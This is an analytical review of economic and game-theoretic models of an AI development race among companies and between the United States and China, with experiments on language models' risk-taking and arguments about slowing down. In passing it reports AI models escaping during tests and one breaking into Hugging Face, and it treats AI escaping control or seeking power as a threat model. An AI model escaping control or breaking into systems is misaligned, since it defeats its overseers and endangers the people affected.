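*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models with Domingos and Han's participants in the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely 22 and 33 per cent of the time, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

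The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 12 to 15 per cent of the time at all three levels of maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash always made it when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 almost always made it at 10 per cent and almost never at 90. Claude's choices were close to those that would give two players the highest combined payoff, since playing unsafe together has a slightly higher payoff than playing safe together at 10 per cent and a far lower one at 90.

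One sentence in the models' instructions could affect their play more than the rules of the game. In it, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had no comparable effect, but the two are not equivalent, because the researchers told the models what kind of executive to be and only asked the people about themselves.

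In races run by Pham and colleagues, adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play, although the mathematical models suggest it would. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. This is a weak test of the theory because there were few races of each size, and larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions.

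With no personality assigned, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent), similar to the effect Domingos and Han reported. The pattern reversed when the instructions described a risk-taking executive. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders in those races were simply the players that had been unsafe most often. The same problem makes the results for people harder to interpret.

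Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The seven models may well have done better, but nobody knows whether they were responding to the payoffs or just to words such as "safe" and "unsafe".

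### From players to companies

Games like these apply to real development only as far as their assumptions do, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns.

Several of the differences should make real companies more cautious than the players. Companies can talk to each other, sign contracts and inspect each other's work. They also have reputations to protect and can be sued. None of this was true of the participants in the experiment. But how people play for a few pounds is a poor guide to how executives behave when billions of dollars and their own positions are at stake.

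Companies also have more choices than the participants did. They can be careful about some dangers but not others, and they can speed up or slow down as they learn more, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. They also don't know the risk, which the participants saw on the screen in every round. OpenAI, for example, had underestimated what its model could do before the model broke into Hugging Face. A company that thinks it is in a low-risk race might actually be in a prisoner's dilemma.

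The games are more useful for working out which facts would settle the question. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for training, so a developer that skipped it would work 1.2 times as fast. Under Han and colleagues' rule for a race with a very large prize, developers would jointly gain from the monitoring only if skipping it gave each of them more than a 17 per cent chance of ruin, which is a high threshold for a single precaution. But the rule assumes that they all benefit from reaching the prize earlier. If they gain nothing from that, the monitoring is worth it to them whenever the expected loss from an accident exceeds the cost of the extra computing power.

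## Models of racing under a shared danger

In the games described so far, waiting does not make a technology safer. A real slowdown could give safety research time to catch up, and two economic models from the autumn of 2026 include this effect. Both assume that a disaster ruins every company.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is its total progress so far. Safety is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a steady rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.

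A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company's capability is above the safety level, and it would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, may be constant or grow with the distance between capability and safety. A company that pauses above the safety level stays in danger until safety catches up, because its existing models are still risky.

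A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, *β*, with its rival's, so if both race, each one's profit grows at *α* − *β*. The companies discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose that *r* is 0.2 a year, *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.1, and that both companies are exactly at the safety level and earn profits of 1 a year. If they pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year without any danger, and each company is worth 1/(0.2 − 0.05), or 6.67. If they race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year, but they face a constant hazard *h*, and each is worth 1/(0.1 + *h*). The two values are equal when *h* is 0.05, which means about a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. Both companies do better by pacing themselves if the hazard is above that level, but if it is below, both do better by racing,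 and the claim that a race harms everyone in it is false.

### Racing when both companies prefer restraint

Even if both companies would be better off pacing, they may still race. Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so *α* and *β* now matter separately. Let *α* be 0.3 and *β* be 0.2.

If both companies slow from full speed to half speed, each gives up 5 percentage points of growth. A company that slows down alone gives up 15 points, because its rival keeps advancing. Its slowing removes the danger only while it is in the lead, because the danger depends on the more advanced company. A leader whose rival always races will therefore slow down only if the hazard is above 0.15.

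Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each company's speed is its best choice from every position, whether ahead, behind or level. With a constant hazard, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.05 and 0.15 in this example.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.67 | 7.69 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 5.00 | Racing or pacing |
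| 0.20 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.10, the companies are in much the same position as players in a stag hunt. Waiting is worthwhile for the leader if it expects its rival to catch up and then pace alongside it, but if it expects the rival to keep racing, waiting would only lose it the lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, waiting for a rival that keeps racing would reduce the leader's payoff by just 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to keep the leader racing.

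Faster safety research favours pacing because the companies give up less growth. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall to 0.02 and 0.06. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too if the danger grows with the distance from safety, because the most dangerous years of a race then come late. But when the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

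Companies that start too far above the safety level may race even when pacing is an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.10, they gain from pausing only if safety catches up within about 2.3 years. During a longer pause, they would give up too much growth and spend too long in danger. An agreement to slow down could therefore come too late to benefit the companies, although it might still benefit everyone else.

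Two companies can also sometimes do better than strict pacing. For hazards between 0.05 and 0.10 in this example, they have an equilibrium in which they take turns developing above the safety level, and each earns more than it would by pacing. The best agreement for the companies may therefore leave some risk of disaster, including for people who never agreed to it.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

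Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability begins to earn money and create danger only at deployment, which is also when the rival learns of it.

Suppose each company paces until it detects the other racing, and then races forever. A company that cheats can build up a lead until it is detected, and its rival can never catch up. In the example above, cheating becomes worthwhile at a hazard of 0.10 if detection takes longer than about four years, and at a hazard of 0.06 if it takes eight months. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the companies have only a little to gain from restraint. Below a hazard of 0.05 they can't sustain pacing even if detection is very fast, and from 0.15 upwards they can sustain it however long detection takes.

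Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access like an employee's) report on their internal progress. The need for this is probably greater than their model implies, because in the model a hidden capability is harmless and useless until deployment. Real developers use unreleased AI models for their own research, and some of those models have escaped during tests.

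*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which a company that stops cannot restart. Here the danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends when both companies stop. If each immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. In one example, a company whose rival has developed nothing stops after 1.9 units of development, while two active competitors continue to 3.5, where the hazard is almost twice as high.

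If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If each company thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping immediately becomes possible.

Faster monitoring can even hinder restraint at intermediate levels of trust. A company may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and faster monitoring reduces what it loses by waiting. If both wait, neither stops. To avoid this, monitoring has to be fast enough that a company can stop first and expect its rival to follow almost immediately.

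### How the contest and the shared hazard combine

In Gan's model, three companies compete during the period from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of all three. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and companies that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning it.

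A lead only moderately improves a company's chance of winning this prize. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when all three are level. A three-month lead raises its chance to only about 38 per cent.

In the model, delay reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard for a company to accept the delay. The total hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. If it is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total of about 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance.

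If a common rule sets the same research share for every company, a month's delay does not change any company's chance of winning the prize. It reduces each company's expected payoff by only 0.25 per cent, because the prize comes later and is discounted. The companies would jointly accept a month's delay if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.0025.

A company that delays alone also becomes less likely to win the prize, which adds 2.5 per cent to its loss, for a total of 2.75 per cent a month. Its delay reduces the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three companies would, so it slows down only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least 8.25 points.

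The contest thus makes the required reduction 11 times as large, and the shared hazard triples it, for a combined factor of 33. The table compares the cases with both, only one, and neither.

| Forces at work | Required reduction in hazard per month | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard (a race) | 8.25 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
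| Contest only | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 per cent. The rule ends the contest and makes each company take full account of the hazard from its own research. The share of the reduction that comes from ending the contest depends on which change Gan makes first. If the contest ends first, the chance falls to 12 per cent, so ending it accounts for 91 per cent of the reduction. If companies first take full account of the hazard, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and ending the contest then accounts for the remaining 39 per cent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

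Neither order is more correct, because the two forces multiply each other. The shared hazard still matters despite the 91 per cent figure, because without the hazard, companies competing for the same prize would spend only 3.1 per cent of their computing power on research.

Gan mainly reports the danger, but the companies' expected payoffs can be calculated from the same numbers. In the race, they have a 25 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and wait 18 months for their reward. Under the common rule, they have a 94 per cent chance and wait 69 months. After discounting, each company's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule, so the race leaves all of them much worse off.

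Even a much looser rule would help the companies. If it could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, they would spend 7.7 per cent of their computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent. Each company's expected payoff would still be about twice as high as in the race.

### One company's restraint, open publication and audits

If one company cuts its research to 0.06 per cent on its own, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. On Gan's numbers, the restrained company loses about a fifth of its expected payoff because it now has almost no chance of winning the prize. Each rival more than doubles its expected payoff because it faces less danger and one fewer serious competitor.

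A pledge by all three companies to slow down would not last either, because any one of them could gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore concludes that a rule on speed must bind everyone.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about commitments by a single company. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), if one company credibly commits to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. They may slow down, speed up or, when the first company makes only a small cut, hardly react.

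Gan finds that companies would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would then share one frontier, so no company could get ahead. Each company's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the best choice for each company would also be the best for the industry. The companies would use an average of 0.06 per cent of their computing power for research, even without a rule on speed.

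In practice, open publication would fall short of this. Companies could still gain an advantage by publishing late or keeping some research private. The model also leaves out foreign companies outside the arrangement, which could use the findings. Developers would probably resist full publication as strongly as a limit on speed, because they would have to give up the lead that their investors are paying for.

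Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up, but it could reduce the danger if the audits led to more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The companies would offset part of the benefit by using all their remaining computing power for research. If they also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

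### Whether more companies make the race worse

In the main version of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more companies make the race more dangerous. But Polborn (2025) had earlier concluded in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that two rivals are usually the worst case.

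In the 2025 model, each company decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe happens if any company crosses an unknown limit. The danger depends only on the least restricted technology, so a company with tighter restrictions than its rivals weakens its own technology without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all the companies therefore choose the same level of restriction, which can be only as strict as the company that values winning most will keep to, however cautious the others are.

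Suppose a catastrophe would harm a company ten times as much as winning would benefit it, and technology that is 1 per cent stronger improves a company's odds of winning by about 3 per cent. A company without rivals would take no risk. In the safest equilibrium, two competing companies accept a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe, and ten competing companies accept a 2.6 per cent chance. If the same 1 per cent advantage improves the odds of winning by about 35 per cent, these chances rise to 42 and 21 per cent. Another equilibrium always exists in which every company drops all its restrictions, because a company would achieve nothing by tightening its own restrictions alone.

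Adding companies reduces the danger in this model because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe harms each company just as much. In Gan's main version, by contrast, each company causes a smaller share of the danger as their number grows, so it has less reason to slow down. Gan also tests a version in which the danger from each company's research stays the same however many companies there are. The pressure to race then peaks at three companies, but the total danger still rises from one company to five because more of them are creating it.

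AI companies may create danger in two ways. If the main threat is one model escaping control, the danger may depend mostly on how careless the least careful company is. If every new model adds its own risk, the number of companies matters as well. Merging developers could therefore reduce the danger or increase it, and the models of racing do not establish which.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find support for a stronger version of the claim that races harm everyone in them. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

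### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan's 18 months, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast AI would progress and how hard it would be to make safe.

Gan also chose the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, setting it so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. At the resulting speed, a month's delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3 points. Discounting and the shared hazard could explain why companies refuse a month's delay that reduces the hazard by up to 0.75 points, so the contest has to explain the rest. The contest therefore plays a large role partly because Gan assumed such a fast race.

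The gain from restraint is much smaller in a less dangerous scenario. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. Ending the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the reduction on average. Under the common rule, the period lasts about 48 months and each company's expected payoff is about 19 per cent higher than in the race.

That smaller gain depends on Gan's low discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, the rate in the Fudenberg and Koh example, a company would prefer the 18-month race with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe to the 48-month schedule, though a shorter delay might still benefit the company. In the 75 per cent scenario, the common rule would be better for every company even at the higher rate.

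The model can't reproduce a race in which companies spend half of their computing power on research if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the shared hazard would make them spend more than that even without a contest. This is a serious limitation, since the median AI researcher in surveys Gan cites puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. However, the surveys did not ask specifically about a rapid race, in which Gan expects the risk to be higher.

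The fit also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so a slower company faces a high monthly hazard for longer, and delay becomes less valuable. But when Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead of refitting it, companies race even harder in these short periods, spending 95 per cent of their computing power on research.

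The common rule is also hard to imagine in practice. Research almost stops at 0.06 per cent. The companies reach the end in 69 months only because their computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold. Gan leaves out the income from customers who would use this computing power, and does not ask whether investors would keep paying for it if models hardly improved.

### What has to be true for every developer to lose

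In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race leaves both companies worse off if they lose more from the hazard than they gain from the extra growth. In the example, racing adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so if a disaster ends all profits, both are worse off when the hazard is above 0.05. If each disaster instead permanently cut both companies' profits by a tenth and the race continued, the hazard would have to be above 0.5, or more than one disaster every two years. The AI accidents of 2026 had no comparable effect on the industry's profits.

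For a slowdown to help, it must also make the technology safer. In Gan's model, if safety research made no progress during a delay, companies would only spend longer in danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. A slowdown might hold back safety research if that research needs the most capable models, but Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate however slowly the companies go.

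Finally, each company must expect to do better under joint restraint than in the race. The companies in Gan's model are equals, but a real developer may think it is likely to win. Suppose restraint gives each of three companies an equal chance at the prize. In the 75 per cent scenario, even a company certain to win the race would do better under restraint, because winning is worth little if a catastrophe will probably follow. In the 25 per cent scenario, a company that puts its chance of winning above about 46 per cent would rather race. The leader would more readily accept a rule that preserved its advantage, but its rivals would then gain less from restraint.

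## The case for continuing to race, and the replies

Only some of the people who want AI developers to keep racing reject the claim that a race harms everyone in it. Those who warn about careless rivals, or about China, often accept that racing is dangerous but argue that slowing down would be worse, or that nobody could enforce an agreement to slow down. Those who defend the race for the sake of customers, new companies or medical progress are more likely to think it does more good than harm.

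### When a careful developer slows down

If the most careful developer slows down and nobody follows, a less careful one takes the lead and gains customers, staff and influence over what the industry and its regulators treat as normal practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company near the front can start a "race to the top" instead. It can publish safety methods for its rivals to adopt, and it can attract staff who care about them. A leading company, he writes, can "pull others upward with more force". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

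Other developers did adopt classifiers similar to Anthropic's, but there is little evidence beyond Amodei's word of how often a company's example influences its rivals. He weakens the case for leading regardless of the consequences by conceding that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can raise its rivals' standards to some extent without leading.

Suppose a careful developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins the race, and a careless rival has a 20 per cent chance. If they are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 12.5 per cent. If the careful developer slows down and wins only one time in five, the risk rises to 17 per cent. But a close race may make both developers less careful. If racing raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk while both race is 18.75 per cent, and the careful developer would lower it to 17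 per cent by dropping back.

Nearly every developer can justify its own speed by arguing that slowing down would hand the lead to a careless rival, since few will see themselves as the careless one. The argument also applies only to slowing down alone. Under a common rule, no developer hands its lead to another, so Amodei can accept the argument and still call for a coordinated slowdown.

### The United States and China

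American politicians apply the same reasoning to countries. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, the newspaper reported (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

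This argument is strongest if a short lead can become permanent, which might happen once AI speeds up AI research. A lead of a few months could then decide which government has the strongest weapons and the best surveillance for decades. Amodei shares this fear and rejects a complete halt partly because of it. But in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he replies that companies can slow down without stopping. They would go on training models, but would take the time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. "Progress will still seem fast", he writes, and he expects the United States to keep its lead.

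How soon Chinese developers would catch up depends on how much American developers slowed down. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind. If Chinese developers kept to their present speed, the gap would close in 15 months with American developers working at four fifths of their present speed, and in six months with them working at half speed.

The gap would close more slowly if Chinese developers slowed down too, and Amodei wants to limit their computing power by having Washington stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These limits would make a slowdown less risky for the United States, but they also make China less likely to join one. Its commerce ministry reacted with hostility. Salib (2026), in *How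 to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI ever became powerful enough to outweigh these factors, the United States might not be able to control it either.

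### RAND's model of two states

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) try to give both sides of this debate a neutral model. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. One is certain to build AGI first. The winner receives a payoff of *A*, and the loser receives a smaller payoff, *B*, which is still positive because the loser can use the technology too.

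If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The table shows a country's average payoff.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
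|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to the baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates has a better chance of winning, which is worth (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller. If its rival accelerates, the country always does better by accelerating too, because it loses *c* either way.

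Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one quarter, so that the gain from accelerating is 20.

| Shared cost | Both restrained | Both accelerate | Accelerating alone | Restrained alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 10 | Stag hunt |

Trust matters only in the stag hunt. A country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost, *c*. With a shared cost of 30, it has to be more than two thirds sure that its rival will hold back. With a cost of 80, it has to be only more than one quarter sure. With a cost of 10, it does better by accelerating even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. So a government should accelerate if it believes that winning is worth far more than coming second, that speed greatly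 improves its chances, that the shared danger is small or that its rival is already racing.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one builds AGI, with both earning income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose that each earns 5 per round if both are restrained and 3 if both accelerate, that a country accelerating alone earns 7, and that *c* is 10. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Restraint can then last if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one half. If the chance is higher, the race will probably end before a country can punish its rival for cheating. The threat also fails if the countries can't see what each other is doing, and Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential to any agreement.

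The model assumes that racing harms everyone, so it cannot test that claim. Speed affects who builds AGI first but not when, so the countries gain nothing from an earlier arrival. In the one-off game, two accelerating countries have the same chances as two restrained ones, and each is worse off by exactly *c*.

Abraham and colleagues also assume the countries are equals, which would not hold if a pacing deal kept China in second place. With the numbers above, such a deal would be worth 20 to China instead of 60. If China had even a one-in-four chance of winning an open race, it could expect 40 − *c* from racing, and would prefer to race whenever *c* was below 20. This supports Salib's view that the terms of a deal have to leave China something to gain.

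Another assumption is that governments set the pace and companies follow. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies asked to slow down, and the government refused.

### The triple risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States should avoid provoking a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI.

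The danger of losing is the usual reason for racing, but it is also a reason to avoid a race, since at most one country can win. Fear of losing can make almost any risk look acceptable. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. In RAND's model, such officials would give *B*, the value of coming second, a very low number. If they set it at −100 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would rise from 20 to 50, and they would hold back only if the shared cost was above 50.

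War could start in several ways. AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might overestimate their strength. Automated weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a country falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that neither China nor the United States is likely to attack the other's data centres now, because both have nuclear weapons and politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if one country's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

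In RAND's model, the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, but the danger of war would probably be greater if both did. Suppose the harm is 10 if one accelerates and 40 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 30 by holding back and only 20 by accelerating, so the rival's acceleration would no longer be a reason to race. The countries would be playing chicken, a game in which each wants to do the opposite of the other, and each would try to convince its rival that it will never slow down.

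Loss of control could deprive the winner of the prize. Abraham and colleagues subtract a penalty from the winner's payoff, but the winner still receives *A*. If acceleration carries a chance *r* that AI escapes control and both countries get nothing, accelerating alone is worth 80(1 − *r*), compared with 60 from joint restraint. A country that expects its rival to hold back will therefore do the same if *r* is above 25 per cent. Rendall and colleagues do not estimate *r*. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought AI was at least as likely as not to seek power by 2043, but an AI might seek power without getting it.

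Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same danger as an argument for racing. He wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of its lead to work on safety when it matters most. The leader could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues accept his fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but point out that an American monopoly might produce a dictator at home. They add that his plan requires China not to attack before the United States succeeds and Washington to care about safety once it is ahead. In practice, a lead of a few months also leaves little time for safety work, and the government that fought hardest for that lead will be the most reluctant to give any of it up.

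Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They find that American companies and officials have done most to spread that story, and that China does not seem to be racing, at least in public. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme. But in a stag hunt, a false belief about a rival can do as much harm as a true one. If the United States accelerates because it wrongly thinks China is racing, it gives China good reason to race.

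They are less confident about enforcing limits on AI. Governments might not accept the monitoring that a treaty would need, and better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They therefore put more hope in safety research, which a country could share even with a rival. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

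Shared safety research could also make racing more attractive. In the RAND example, research that cut the shared loss from 30 to 10 would raise each country's payoff from 30 to 50 if both were already racing. But it would also turn the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so countries that had been holding back might start racing and end up with 50 each instead of 60.

### Customers and newcomers

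A person can defend the AI race on the grounds that it benefits customers, as a price war does. That person can agree that the leading companies would be better off if they all held back, and oppose joint restraint for that reason.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, which they considered critical to American technological supremacy. Their firm makes its money from start-ups, and they wrote two years before the slowdown proposals of 2026. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar worry among critics of the slowdown, who fear it could strengthen the largest companies just as many others are trying to catch up.

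Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies' calls for a slowdown may be sincere, but thinks they would also profit from one. A slowdown would give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid progress creates, a term that in technology usually means capability that products and customers have not yet caught up with. A company could then earn more from its existing models before it had to pay for better ones.

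Safety rules can also favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If tests and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its annualised third-quarter revenue on them, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half of its revenue. If restraint drove start-ups out of business, not every developer would be better off under it.

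The best reply is that limiting how fast the most capable models improve holds back the leaders first. If those models stopped improving altogether, a company six months behind could catch up in six months. The slowdown would protect the leaders only if the rules also held back or burdened the companies behind them, or if the leaders used the agreement to stop competing on price. Legislators could exempt small developers from the expensive requirements until their models became dangerous. But they could not exempt every newcomer, because a well-funded one can build a dangerous model as quickly as an established company.

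Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects mainly to letting the industry make the rules. He notes that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. But Karpf also calls the present race between a few unregulated companies a recipe for "the worst possible outcomes". His objection therefore supports having governments set the limits rather than continuing to race.

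### What delay would cost

Although he wants to slow down, Amodei makes a strong case for speed. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If AI does bring such cures, people will die because of any delay.

Whether a delay is worth the lost benefits depends on the size of the disaster it might prevent. Suppose that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so that a year's delay would lose that many. Since there are about 8 billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. But if the worst likely disaster would kill a million people, the delay would lose more lives than it saved even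 if it were certain to prevent that disaster. People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about which of these dangers is real.

The delay also has to be useful. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little about such dangers by studying those models. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

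Slowing frontier AI development may not delay the benefits by the same amount. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics think even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before anyone benefits. If a new drug spends years in trials, a model that arrives six months later might delay the drug by less than six months, though better models might also shorten the trials.

Caution could even save time. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that slower development is smoother and therefore faster in the end. An accident can stall a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for a time. If a serious AI accident would halt progress for five years, a slowdown that delays progress by one year saves time overall if it makes the accident more than 20 percentage points less likely. Preventing smaller accidents would not justify so long a delay on these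 grounds, and the breaches of 2026 held up training by only weeks at a time.

Developers lose income by delaying, so racing can leave them better off. Suppose that in RAND's repeated game each side earns 7 per round when both accelerate and 5 when both hold back, and that AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round. Each side then collects income for an average of nine rounds before AGI arrives, and earns 18 more in total if both accelerate. Both gain from racing if the shared cost to each is below 18, and lose if it is higher.

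## Standards and shared testing that could allow quick and safe release

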